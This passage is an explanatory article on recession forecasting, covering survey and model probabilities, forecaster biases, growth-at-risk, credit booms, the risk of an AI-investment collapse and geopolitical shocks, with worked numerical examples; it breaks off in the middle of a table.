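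A simplified version of the calculation shows why such models need time. Suppose quarterly growth averages 3 percent in expansions and −1 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both, and that the chance of being in recession starts at 10 percent. Then GDP falls by 1 percent. On these assumptions a fall of that size is 3.6 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so the probability of recession rises to

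(0.10 × 3.6) ÷ (0.10 × 3.6 + 0.90) ≈ 29 percent.

If GDP falls by 1 percent again and the economy has stayed in the same state, the probability rises to about 59 percent, so even two negative quarters would not bring it to Hamilton's threshold in this example. A much larger fall would bring it there in a single quarter.

Hamilton also waits for an extra quarter of GDP data before publishing a reading, to reduce the effect of revisions, so his index comes later than the panel's probability for the current quarter. But his index and the Chauvet–Piger model estimate the chance of a recession rather than the chance of a single quarter of falling GDP.

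Economists can test these models on decades of old data, but the models have only a short record in actual use. Hamilton began publishing his index in the mid-2000s, and only two recessions have occurred since then. Tests on earlier recessions are less convincing, especially when they use revised data or the researchers already knew the dates their model had to match.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Kalshi, a US exchange that opened in 2021, offers contracts on whether there will be a recession by a given date. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 20 cents implies a probability of about 20 percent.

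The price is only an approximate probability. Fees discourage traders from correcting small errors, and in a market with little trading a few large orders can move the price. Some buyers may also want insurance. A business owner who would lose money in a recession might pay 25 cents for a contract that she thinks is worth 20.

Prediction markets have two practical advantages over the Philadelphia Fed's survey. Prices change as news arrives, while the panel answers only once a quarter. A contract can also cover a whole year, so a reader doesn't have to guess how several quarterly risks are related.

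However, the contract's definition of recession matters a great deal. Kalshi has defined it as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Such a contract would have paid out for 2022 based on BEA's early figures, but not for 2001 based on current figures.

Kalshi's record is too short to show whether its recession prices are accurate. The NBER has dated no recession since the exchange opened, so the record can show false alarms but not whether traders would foresee a recession. At the historical rate, it would take almost 30 years to observe four recessions.

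## Why do expert forecasters miss turning points?

Forecasters miss the start of recessions partly because a point forecast usually shows continued growth even when the forecaster sees a large risk of recession. As a group, they also revise their forecasts too slowly, and the first GDP figures can fail to show a downturn for months. There is little evidence that they miss recessions by copying one another. The Federal Reserve may also prevent some of the recessions that forecasters foresee, so the ones that do occur would mostly be those they didn't foresee.

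### Point forecasts and the less likely outcome

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of about 2.5 percent over the next year if the expansion continues and about −2 percent if there is a recession. In each case, outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. She could report the mode (the most likely outcome), the median (growth is equally likely to be above or below it) or the mean (the probability-weighted average).

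| Chance of recession | Mode (percent) | Median (percent) | Mean (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 60% | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The mode does not change until a recession becomes more likely than not, then falls by 4.5 points. The mean falls steadily as the risk rises but stays above zero until the chance of recession passes 56 percent.

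The Fed asks its policymakers for the most likely outcome, so their projections can show growth even when they see a substantial risk of recession. The Philadelphia Fed publishes its panel's median forecast, which would also show growth if 40 percent of the panel forecast a recession. In February 2008 the median showed growth, although the panel put the risk of a fall in GDP at almost 50 percent.

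If the panel's members always reported the mode, however, their growth forecasts should be too high on average. In the example, a forecaster who did so with a 15 percent recession risk every year would overestimate growth by an average of 0.7 point (0.15 × 4.5). *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that the panel's average forecast of growth over a year was only 0.23 point too high between 1968 and 2016, with a standard error of 0.20, and that the average error for unemployment three quarters ahead was zero. Many panel members therefore seem to report something closer to a mean.

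A forecaster's point forecast sometimes contradicts the probabilities the same forecaster reports, a puzzle Clements (2014) examined in *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?*. The panel's probabilities don't depend on whether forecasters report a mode or a mean as their point forecast, but they have also given little warning more than two quarters ahead.

### Slow revisions

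Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test of whether forecasters take in news fast enough. It uses the regression

outcome − current forecast = α + β × (current forecast − previous forecast),

where both forecasts are for the same period. If forecasters use all the available news at once, their latest revision says nothing about their remaining error, and β is zero. A positive β means they revised too little. With a β of 0.5 and an α of zero, a group that cuts its growth forecast from 2 to 1 percent should expect growth of 0.5 percent.

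According to Bordalo and colleagues, β in the 2015 study averaged close to 0.7 across 13 variables in the Philadelphia Fed's survey and was significantly positive for eight of them. In the simplest version of the model, the average forecast moves 1 ÷ (1 + β) of the way to the right answer each quarter, or about 59 percent with a β of 0.7. *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2008) found that the average forecast error takes roughly six months to a year to halve after a shock. US recessions since 1968 have lasted 11 months on average, so much of the error can remain until a recession is nearly over.

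Differences in how forecasters read the news are a better explanation than some forecasts being out of date. Only about 2 percent of the panel's members leave their growth forecast unchanged in a typical quarter. In about 75 percent of quarters, fewer than 80 percent of members revised their growth forecasts in the same direction.

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on the panel's average, and got different answers:

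| Forecast | β for the panel's average | β for individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over a year | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Unemployment three quarters ahead | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The negative coefficient for growth means that individuals tend to revise too much, although neither growth estimate is significant at the 5 percent level. The average forecast can still underreact when individuals overreact. Suppose ten forecasters expect growth of 2 percent when the outlook worsens to 0 percent. Five notice and cut their forecasts too far, to −0.5 percent, while the other five change nothing. The average forecast is 0.75 percent, which is still too high.

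For unemployment, individual forecasters underreact too, and both coefficients are highly significant. This result matters more for recessions because rising unemployment is one of their clearest signs.

Economists still disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact or underreact to news. Jeff Fuhrer, who studied the same survey and other US and European surveys, concluded that respondents significantly underreact. Reporting mistakes can also look like overreaction, because a forecaster who mistakenly reports too high a number makes her revision larger and her later error more negative. Bordalo and colleagues still found overreaction when they compared errors at one horizon with revisions at another.

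The regression suggests correcting a forecast by adding β times its latest revision, but this is unreliable in a crisis. In February 2009 the panel raised its unemployment forecast for the end of the year from 7.7 to 8.9 percent. With a β of 0.82, the correction adds another point and gives 9.9 percent, the actual rate. This is not an independent test, because the data used to estimate β include 2009. In May 2020 the panel raised its forecast for the fourth quarter from 3.6 to 11.0 percent. The actual rate was 6.8 percent, so the correction, which gives about 17 percent, would have made the forecast much worse.

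The Fed staff's record also suggests that slow revision only partly explains why forecasters miss turning points. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) estimated a β of 0.23 for the staff's growth forecasts and 0.13 for unemployment, neither distinguishable from zero. By this test the staff took in news reasonably well, yet they did not foresee the depth of the 2007–09 recession either.

### Which news changes forecasts

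*Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs, November 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, found that news about the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate matters most when forecasters revise their short-term forecasts. Unemployment news is particularly important for forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment, while the Treasury bill rate matters more for forecasts of inflation and short-term interest rates.

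This may help explain why forecasters recognise recessions a few months after they begin. The unemployment rate is a sensible guide, but it usually rises clearly only once a recession is under way, so forecasters who wait for it to rise before cutting their growth forecasts will be late. They may still be right to wait, since reacting strongly to less reliable data would produce more false alarms.

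### Reasons to follow the crowd or stand out

Forecasters have a reason to stay near the consensus, because one who wrongly predicts a recession alone may lose credibility, while one who misses a recession along with everyone else shares the blame. Competition for attention gives them a reason to depart from it. Suppose 20 forecasters compete to be the most accurate, each sees a 15 percent chance of recession, and 19 of them forecast similar growth. If the last one does the same, she has about a 5 percent chance of winning. Forecasting a recession she thinks unlikely raises her chance to 15 percent.

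One common test checks whether forecasts that differ from the consensus go too far or not far enough. Suppose the consensus for growth is 2 percent and a forecaster says 3 percent. Growth will tend to be above 3 percent if she is herding, because she has held back, and below 3 percent if she is exaggerating. Clements applied this test to forecasts of annual growth and inflation, and found that forecasters exaggerate their differences except at the shortest horizon, where they tend to herd. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied it to the *Wall Street Journal*'s housing forecasters from 2006 to 2010, a period that includes the housing crash, and also found that forecasters moved away from the consensus.

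Ordinary errors can look like strategy in these tests. A forecaster who reports 3.5 percent because of a faulty calculation, then returns to the consensus of 2.5 percent the next quarter, appears to be herding even if she never looked at anyone else's forecast. In the test above, the same error looks like exaggeration. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) took these problems into account and found no support for herding in the Philadelphia Fed survey's growth and inflation forecasts from 1981 to 2013.

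Gemmi and Valchev tried to separate strategy from simple overreaction by adding to the regression the gap between the last survey's published average and the forecaster's own previous forecast. The coefficient on this gap was 0.57 for growth and 0.44 for unemployment. So for a given revision, a forecaster who had been 1 point below the published average on growth made a new forecast that was about 0.6 point too low. Panel members would have been more accurate if they had given more weight to the published average.

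The Fed staff's forecasts showed no significant bias of this kind for growth or unemployment. Gemmi and Valchev take this as evidence that the survey's forecasters have a motive to stand out, because the Fed staff write for policymakers and do not compete for customers. The survey is anonymous, but they argue that panel members submit the same forecasts to it as to surveys that publish names. Overconfidence could also make forecasters rely too much on their own analysis, and a comparison with a single institution cannot rule that out.

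Forecasters' desire to stand out can't explain why the panel as a whole missed recessions. They exaggerate in opposite directions, so their exaggerations largely cancel out, and Gemmi and Valchev estimate that these exaggerations make the average forecast more accurate.

Forecasters may follow the Fed too closely, however. *Fed Communication and Market Attention* (Milo, 2026) analyzes more than 300,000 reports from professional forecasters and finds that Fed communications move their economic forecasts toward the Fed's own. The communications improved forecasts of near-term interest rate policy but made forecasts of the economy worse. This could be one reason the Fed and private forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. Warsh's reduction in Fed communication should test this, but it is too recent to show results.

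### Early data that hide a downturn

In January 2009, BEA estimated that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2008. It revised the fall to 6.2 percent a month later, and its current figure is about 8.5 percent. The first estimate therefore put the level of GDP about 1.2 percent too high. By a common rule of thumb, an output loss of 1 percent adds about half a point to the unemployment rate, so this overestimate could account for up to 0.6 point of the panel's 1-point error in February 2009.

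Early estimates can also have the wrong sign, as in the first quarter of 2001. One reason is that BEA publishes the first estimate before it has complete data for the quarter. It fills some of the gaps by extending recent trends, which makes the estimate too optimistic when activity has just begun to drop.

But GDP is revised up as well as down, and a forecaster who had learned to expect downward revisions would have been wrong about the second quarter of 2022. Forecasters also have better evidence than GDP, yet the panel forecast growth for most of 2008 even though payrolls were falling. And revisions to data for the quarters around a peak cannot explain forecasts made a year earlier, before any decline had begun.

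### Policy that prevents recessions

The Fed cuts interest rates when it expects the economy to weaken. If the cuts work, the recession does not happen and the forecast looks like a false alarm. Suppose that 20 recessions threaten over a long period, forecasters foresee 10 of them, and the Fed prevents six of those 10. Fourteen recessions then occur, and forecasters foresaw only four of them, or 29 percent, although they foresaw half of the 20 that threatened.

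The Fed's projections include this effect from the start because each policymaker assumes the interest rate path they consider best. In December 2025, 14 of 19 policymakers expected unemployment to end 2026 at 4.4 or 4.5 percent. *Policymakers' unemployment rate projection distribution* (2025), by the asset manager Payden & Rygel, suggested that policymakers expected recent rate cuts to stabilise the labour market, and perhaps did not want to forecast anything worse. It also warned that unemployment rarely stays stable for more than a year. Unemployment later fell to about 4.1 percent.

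Private forecasters have to guess how the Fed will respond. In *Perceptions about Monetary Policy*, Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam found that forecasters' views of how strongly the Fed reacts to the economy vary substantially over time and change after interest rate surprises. Sastry (2022) found that markets are surprised by how much the Fed loosens policy after bad news. Investors may underestimate the Fed's response, which would make them too pessimistic about employment. They may also put too little weight on the bad news itself, which would make them too optimistic.

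Recessions that the Fed prevented are hard to count because they don't appear in the NBER's chronology. The best-documented cases give little support to the idea that prevention explains most of the forecasters' misses. The Fed cut its interest rate from 5.25 percent in September 2007 to almost zero by the end of 2008, and a severe recession happened anyway. In 2023 the staff forecast a recession that did not occur, but the Fed raised rates further that year, so rate cuts could not have prevented it. If the idea were right, the staff's old forecasts should contain many recessions that disappeared after rate cuts. Before the 2007–09 recession, those forecasts showed only a slowdown.

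### What publishing probabilities would fix

The Philadelphia Fed already publishes its panel's probabilities, so the largest gain would come from the Fed.

| Cause of missed recessions | Philadelphia Fed survey | Fed projections | Would probabilities help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts leave out the less likely outcome | Affects the medians | Affects every projection | Yes |
| Slow revision | Clear for unemployment | No significant sign in staff forecasts | No |
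| Incentives | Standing out more than herding | Little sign among staff | Partly |
| Misleading early data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected policy response | Forecasters guess it | Policymakers assume the policy they prefer | Only with a separate question about unchanged policy |

Policymakers could report a serious risk without making recession their main forecast if they gave a probability of recession. Their answers about the balance of risks in October 2007 could have meant a 20 or a 45 percent chance. Probabilities would also reduce the pressure on forecasters who fear looking foolish, because raising an estimate from 15 to 35 percent is less conspicuous than being the only one to predict a recession.

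They would not supply information that forecasters lack. Milo's results suggest that a published Fed probability might also pull private estimates toward it, which would leave readers with less independent evidence.

The Fed would need to tell policymakers which interest rate policy to assume when they estimate the risk of recession. A policymaker might see a 35 percent chance of recession if rates stay where they are and a 20 percent chance if the committee cuts them. If asked only for the risk under their preferred policy, a policymaker who favored cuts would answer 20 percent, even if the committee was unlikely to make them.

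## How can financial stress be turned into a recession probability?

Economists can use a method called growth-at-risk to estimate the full range of GDP growth that tends to follow a given level of financial stress, and from that calculate the chance that GDP will fall. The method responds quickly once a crisis is under way, but critics have found that it gives little advance warning. Fast growth in both debt and asset prices gives earlier warning of a financial crisis, but doesn't show when it will start. The main financial worry in late 2026 was a collapse in AI investment, which most forecasters thought would at worst slow the economy.

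### Growth-at-risk step by step

Growth-at-risk is usually defined as the rate that growth has a 5 percent chance of falling below. If it is −2 percent for the coming year, there is a 5 percent chance that growth will be lower than −2 percent. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, introduced the method. The International Monetary Fund and several central banks have since adopted it.

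The method uses current GDP growth and the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, a weighted average of 105 measures from money, bond and stock markets and from banking. A positive index value means financial conditions are tighter than average, so borrowing is harder or more expensive.

The first step is a quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates the average growth that follows a given level of the index, while a quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile:

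5th percentile of future growth = α + β × current growth + γ × financial conditions index.

Adrian and colleagues estimate separate coefficients for each percentile. For the 5th percentile, the penalty for each miss is its size multiplied by 0.05 if growth was above the line and by 0.95 if growth was below it. If n of 100 outcomes lie below the line, raising the line by a small amount makes those misses larger, which adds to the total penalty in proportion to 0.95 × n. It also makes the other misses smaller, which reduces the penalty in proportion to 0.05 × (100 − n). These effects balance when n is 5, so the best line has 5 percent of outcomes below it.

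In the second step, Adrian and colleagues turn the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles into a full distribution by finding the skewed t-distribution that fits them best. This is a version of the bell curve whose centre, width, tail thickness and lean to one side can all be adjusted. The share of the area under the curve that lies below zero growth is the probability that GDP will shrink over the forecast period.

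### How the lower tail moves

Tighter financial conditions lower median growth and widen the range of outcomes. Both effects pull the lower tail down, but they roughly cancel out in the upper tail. Adrian and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler model, in which growth follows a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation depend on financial conditions. The invented figures below illustrate this for growth over a year.

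| Financial conditions | Median growth (percent) | Standard deviation (points) | 5th percentile (percent) | 95th percentile (percent) | Chance that GDP falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2% |
| Slightly tight | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 8% |
| Very tight | 0.5 | 3.0 | −4.4 | 5.4 | 43% |

The median falls by only half a point between the first two rows, which would hardly be noticeable in a point forecast, but the chance of a fall in GDP more than triples. The 95th percentile barely changes from row to row.

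In the US estimates, the financial index has a much stronger effect on the low percentiles than on the high ones. Current growth has about the same effect on all of them, so it helps to predict the median but not the size of the tail. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, also found that the 5th percentile responded more to financial conditions than the median or the upper percentiles did across 11 advanced economies.

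The lower tail of the growth distribution can move a long way. According to Liberty Street Economics' *What Is “Outlook-at-Risk”?* (2023), there was a 10 percent chance in November 2019 that growth would average less than −0.1 percent over the next four quarters. In November 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed, the same 10 percent chance applied to growth below −9.9 percent.

Neither estimate was close to what followed. GDP was roughly flat over the four quarters of 2009 and fell by 1.0 percent over those of 2020, during the pandemic, so the milder estimate came before the worse year. The 2008 estimate could still have been reasonable, since it gave a 90 percent chance that growth would be above −9.9 percent.

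### The New York Fed's monthly estimates

The New York Fed publishes current estimates on its *Outlook-at-Risk* page on the third Wednesday of each month. The page gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for GDP growth, unemployment and consumer price inflation. The growth figures are averages over the next four quarters, while the unemployment figures are for the rate four quarters ahead.

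This version starts from the Blue Chip survey's average forecast and estimates how wrong it could be. As the New York Fed's *Technical Background* (2023) explains, the quantile regressions relate past Blue Chip errors to a European Central Bank index of stress in US markets. The estimate for growth is then

10th percentile of growth = Blue Chip forecast + 10th percentile of the forecast error at the current level of stress.

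Suppose the Blue Chip forecast is 2.2 percent and, at the current level of stress, there is a 10 percent chance that growth will fall short of the forecast by 2.5 points or more. The 10th percentile for growth is then −0.3 percent, and the chance that GDP shrinks over the year is a little over 10 percent. If higher stress increases that shortfall to 4 points, the 10th percentile drops to −1.8 percent, even if the forecast stays the same.

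The uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement among policymakers, as it is in the Fed's table of past errors. The full range of policymakers' December unemployment projections has fitted inside the middle half of the New York Fed's distribution, except in 2012 and 2020.

Like the Philadelphia Fed's panel, the method gave a false alarm in 2023. In February it estimated a 22 percent chance that growth would average below −1 percent over the next four quarters, and a 36 percent chance that unemployment would be above 5 percent a year later. Liberty Street Economics reported that its 10th percentile for growth was −2.2 percent in May. The economy grew about 3 percent over 2023, and unemployment stayed below 4 percent.

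The New York Fed's 22 percent is lower than the panel's estimates of 40 to 45 percent for each quarter of 2023, but it is the probability of a much worse event. Since 1968, GDP has fallen by more than 1 percent over four quarters only during or just after recessions. The New York Fed's figure was therefore roughly the probability of a serious recession, and 22 percent is high for that.

### Do financial conditions give advance warning?

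Adrian and colleagues tested their method by forecasting each quarter from 1993 onward using only earlier data. The estimated percentiles were almost the same as those from the full sample, even though the early data did not include the 2007–09 crisis. Adding the financial index often made the forecast distributions more accurate and rarely made them less so.

That test used revised data, because real-time versions of the financial index exist only for recent years. The estimate of the lower tail is also based on very few observations. The study covers 172 quarters, from 1973 to 2015, so the lowest 5 percent is about nine quarters, most of them from the same few recessions.

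Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested the method more strictly in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, using data from 13 advanced economies. They found that financial variables add very little to a forecast that already uses monthly economic data. They could predict average growth to some extent, but they could not estimate the spread or skew of the distribution precisely, and they found no variable that reliably predicted tail risk.

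They say this is because financial conditions mostly worsen along with the economy. The Chicago Fed's index closely follows an index of real activity, and interest rates for risky borrowers jump during a contraction or just before it. They conclude that investors "price the risk only once they see it." Reichlin similarly said that the yield curve predicts recessions in some periods and fails in others.

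In early 2020, models with financial variables picked up the direction of the economy a few weeks sooner than models without them. But none of them came close to predicting the size of the collapse, and a lead of a few weeks doesn't show that they can warn of a recession a year ahead.

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone replied in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks*, written with Patrick Adams, which looked at errors in consensus forecasts instead of at growth itself. This answers part of the criticism, since professional forecasters have already seen the monthly data. They found that the risks around the consensus were partly predictable, and that tight financial conditions pointed to lower growth and higher unemployment than forecasters expected.

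*Understanding Growth-at-Risk* offers a way to reconcile the findings by treating the economy as switching between a state of high, steady growth and a state of low, volatile growth. Financial and economic conditions both affect the chance of a switch, and the long lower tail comes from the possibility of moving into the low-growth state. This makes growth-at-risk very similar to a recession probability. The rarity of the switches would also explain why the tail is so hard to estimate.

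A sharp rise in the estimated risk is useful mainly for confirming that something has gone wrong, months before GDP figures or the NBER could show it. A low reading is much less informative about the following year.

### The excess bond premium

The excess bond premium is a narrower measure of stress that also changes quickly. The economists Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek introduced it in 2012. They started from the credit spread, the extra interest companies pay on their bonds compared with the US government, and removed the part that reflects the companies' risk of default. The rest measures how willing investors are to lend to companies in general.

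Suppose a company's bonds yield 6.5 percent and government bonds yield 4.5 percent, a spread of 2 percentage points. If the company's default risk explains 1.5 points, the remaining 0.5 points are the premium. If investors become more cautious and the company's yield rises to 7.5 percent, while its finances and the government yield stay the same, the premium rises to 1.5 points. When borrowing becomes more expensive in this way, companies are likely to cut investment and hiring.

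Federal Reserve economists convert the average premium into the chance of a recession within 12 months, using the same kind of probit model that the New York Fed uses for the yield curve. They update the figures monthly. The premium's advantage over GDP is that bond prices are available daily and are not revised.

But the criticism of growth-at-risk applies here too. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues tested credit spreads individually as well as in an index, and the result did not improve. They also cite research suggesting that spreads and output move in opposite directions mostly because of how monetary policy responds to the economy. A jump in the premium is therefore a reason to raise the estimated risk of recession over the next few months, but a low premium is weak evidence that there will be no recession next year.

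### Booms in credit and asset prices

Debt builds up over years, so it could give an earlier signal than market prices. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, found that credit spreads gave limited advance information about very low growth, while the debt of households and non-financial companies did signal it in advance. In the later study with Plagborg-Møller, they were more pessimistic about debt too, but could not rule out that debt and market prices matter in combination.

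In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues used data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 to identify three-year periods in which debt had grown unusually fast relative to GDP and asset prices had risen strongly. Debt growth had to be in the top fifth of the sample and asset price growth in the top third. The researchers did this separately for companies, using business debt and share prices, and for households, using household debt and house prices.

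After such a joint boom, the chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40 percent. When neither debt nor asset prices had grown unusually fast, it was about 7 percent. If the risk were the same in each of the three years, those figures would equal about 16 and 2.4 percent a year:

1 − 0.60^(1/3) ≈ 0.16 and 1 − 0.93^(1/3) ≈ 0.024.

These differences are large, and they are based on far more crises than the United States alone has had. However, about 60 percent of the joint booms were not followed by a crisis within three years. The figures also measure the risk of a financial crisis, not of a recession. Severe crises usually bring a recession, but the US recessions of 2001 and 2020 began without a banking crisis, so a country can have low crisis risk and still be close to a recession.

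The results are therefore hard to compare with the Philadelphia Fed's survey, whose forecasts extend only about a year ahead. A credit boom could justify a higher estimate of the probability of a recession within the next three years while leaving the estimate for the next quarter almost unchanged.

### What stress tests leave out

The Federal Reserve also studies severe financial shocks in its annual stress tests of large banks. In the main scenario for 2025, unemployment rose by 5.9 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fell by about 33 percent and commercial property prices by 30 percent. The Fed estimated each bank's losses and found that all 22 banks would have enough capital left to keep lending.

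The Fed does not say how likely the scenario is. It chooses conditions severe enough to test the banks, so the recession is an assumption of the exercise, not a result. The Fed publishes such a scenario every year, whatever the state of the economy, so a scenario with 10 percent unemployment is not a warning.

The results instead help in judging how bad a recession could become. If banks can absorb heavy losses, a fall in asset prices is less likely to cut off credit to the rest of the economy. This is less reassuring when the loans are held outside the banks. Much of the borrowing for AI has been through bonds, so bond investors would take many of the first losses.

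### The AI boom as a recession risk

In late 2026, forecasters named AI investment more often than any other financial risk. Macroeconomists in the *Financial Times* and Booth School survey, dated November 30, named a collapse in AI-related spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, but most often expected that recession to start in 2029 or later.

The two answers are compatible, because the most likely cause of a recession can still be unlikely to occur. If there is a 15 percent chance that a recession will begin next year, and AI would be the cause in half of those cases, the chance of a recession caused by AI beginning next year is 7.5 percent.

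The concern is partly about debt. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, cites Goldman Sachs estimates that borrowers had issued $500 billion of AI-related debt by mid-November and would raise another $420 billion in 2027. The Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), which drew on 151 responses in September, found that members had also become more attentive to the risks of financing AI infrastructure.

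In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer promises to buy the supplier's products. A chipmaker might put $10 billion into an AI company that commits to spending $15 billion on chips. The order raises the chipmaker's expected revenue and supports its share price, but the chipmaker loses both the investment and the order if the AI company fails. The IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counted 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

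These figures do not show that the United States met the conditions for a joint boom in credit and asset prices. That test uses all business debt relative to GDP. The $500 billion is less than 2 percent of annual US GDP, and other companies may be borrowing less than usual. The stock market did not show severe stress either. Figures in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) imply that in early November the S&P 500 was about 6 percent below its October peak.

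#### How much damage a collapse could do

The direct effect of an AI investment reversal on GDP would be smaller than the boom's size suggests, because the United States imports much of the equipment. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips largely offset the contribution of computers and software to GDP growth. If companies stopped buying imported servers, investment and imports would fall together.

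The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a running estimate of growth in the current quarter, illustrates the offset. On November 27, new data raised its estimate of fourth-quarter growth in equipment investment from 13.5 to 23.4 percent. But the estimate for imports rose from 8.2 to 19.3 percent, and the estimate for GDP growth fell from 2.9 to 1.9 percent, then to 1.6 percent by December 8. Not all of this equipment was for AI, but the example shows that rapid growth in investment need not mean rapid growth in GDP.

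Falling share prices could do more harm, because households spend less when their wealth shrinks. Econbrowser cites research from the Banque de France that people spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock market wealth, and that rising share prices accounted for about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by

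$3 trillion × 0.027 ≈ $81 billion,

or about 0.4 percent of annual consumer spending of roughly $22 trillion. Consumption had grown by 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, so it would slow but keep growing. It would take a fall of about $20 trillion to cancel a whole year's growth of that size.

This calculation leaves out the ways a crash could spread. Uncertain companies might postpone hiring, and lenders with losses on AI debt might refuse credit to other borrowers. Econbrowser acknowledges that a disorderly fall in markets would probably increase uncertainty and reduce demand. The financial conditions index and the excess bond premium should detect these effects, but only once they have begun.

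#### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters still expected the economy to grow in 2027. The consensus forecast was 2.2 percent and Goldman Sachs expected 2.7 percent, according to Pringle. The yield-curve model gave a 12.4 percent chance that the economy would be in recession in October 2027, about the historical average.

Most of those who expected the boom to fade still did not forecast a recession. Ma reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expected AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, and share prices to end 2027 about 12 percent below their level in early November. It still thought a recession unlikely as long as demand for AI services held up. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) gives two of its reasons. Data centre projects take a long time to complete, so spending would not stop at once, and technology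 companies have hired few people during the boom. Capital Economics expected equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more.

According to ifeng's *Wall Street Banks Forecast US GDP Growth Slowing to 1.9–2.5% in 2027* (2026), Bank of America's economists thought a collapse in AI investment would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs, raise the risk of recession and force the Fed to cut interest rates. JPMorgan's economists expected only a mild slowdown in AI spending, but warned that the economy's dependence on a single source of growth would magnify any concern about it.

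Michael Pearce, the chief US economist at Oxford Economics, expected strong growth in 2027 but thought the next recession, whenever it came, would be deeper than usual. The government already has large deficits and interest payments, so it would have less room to support the economy. He also expected many companies to wait for a downturn before reorganising their workforces around AI, which would add to job losses. He pointed to the 2001 recession, which was mild in terms of GDP but was followed by job cuts that continued until the summer of 2003.

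The Philadelphia Fed's November 2026 survey asked about the risk of a negative quarter only up to the end of 2027, so a low estimate would provide no reassurance about an AI collapse after that. The estimate could be correct even if AI investment falls in 2028, as Capital Economics expects, or the next recession starts in 2029.

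## How much do wars, oil shocks and other geopolitical events add to recession risk?

A severe geopolitical shock typically lowers US GDP by about 0.3 percent over the following year, which raises the chance of a fall in GDP by only a few percentage points. A lasting jump in oil prices can do more harm, but estimates of how much vary widely. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Philadelphia Fed's panel and the Fed's policymakers raised their inflation forecasts sharply but changed their growth forecasts only slightly. The economy then grew faster than either group had expected, although it is too early to rule out a recession.

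### Measuring geopolitical risk from newspapers

Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, count newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and international tensions. Their main index starts in 1985 and covers ten newspapers (six American, three British and one Canadian) that together publish about 30,000 articles a month. A longer version uses three American papers and goes back to 1900.

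A computer searches for combinations of words, such as "war" within two words of "threat". It skips articles containing words such as "movie", "anniversary" or "obituary", because these often concern fictional or past wars. The index is the share of articles that match, scaled so that its average for 1985 to 2019 is 100. For example, if the average share is 2 percent and 1,200 of this month's 30,000 articles match, or 4 percent, the index is 200.

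To check the search, people read more than 7,000 articles and judged whether each was about rising geopolitical tension. An index based on their judgments had a 0.93 correlation with the automatic one. The three largest spikes between 1985 and 2020 came during the Gulf War, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The index measures press attention, mostly from an American and British point of view, so it can miss dangers that reporters overlook.

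### Effects on investment, employment and growth

Caldara and Iacoviello estimated the effects of geopolitical risk on the US economy with quarterly data from 1986 to 2019. In their model, each of eight variables, including investment, hours worked, share prices and the oil price, depends on recent values of all eight. They assume that geopolitical news can affect the economy within the same quarter but not the other way round. This is plausible because they found that US economic data did not help to predict their geopolitical risk index.

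They then estimated the effects of a large shock, about the average size of the largest tenth of shocks. After about a year, business investment was 1.5 percent lower and hours worked were 0.6 percent lower. When they added GDP to the model, GDP fell by 0.3 percent over the first year. Threats reduced investment and hours even when no attack followed, so a crisis can hurt the economy somewhat before any fighting starts.

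These estimates depend heavily on a few episodes. The Gulf War and the September 11 attacks both came when the economy was already in recession. The model controls for the economy's recent path, but its estimates of the effect of geopolitics may still include some of the damage that those recessions would have done anyway.

The effect on very bad outcomes is larger. Using data for 26 countries from 1900 to 2019, Caldara and Iacoviello estimated how growth changes in the year after a one-standard-deviation rise in a country's own geopolitical risk:

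| Part of the growth distribution | Change in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
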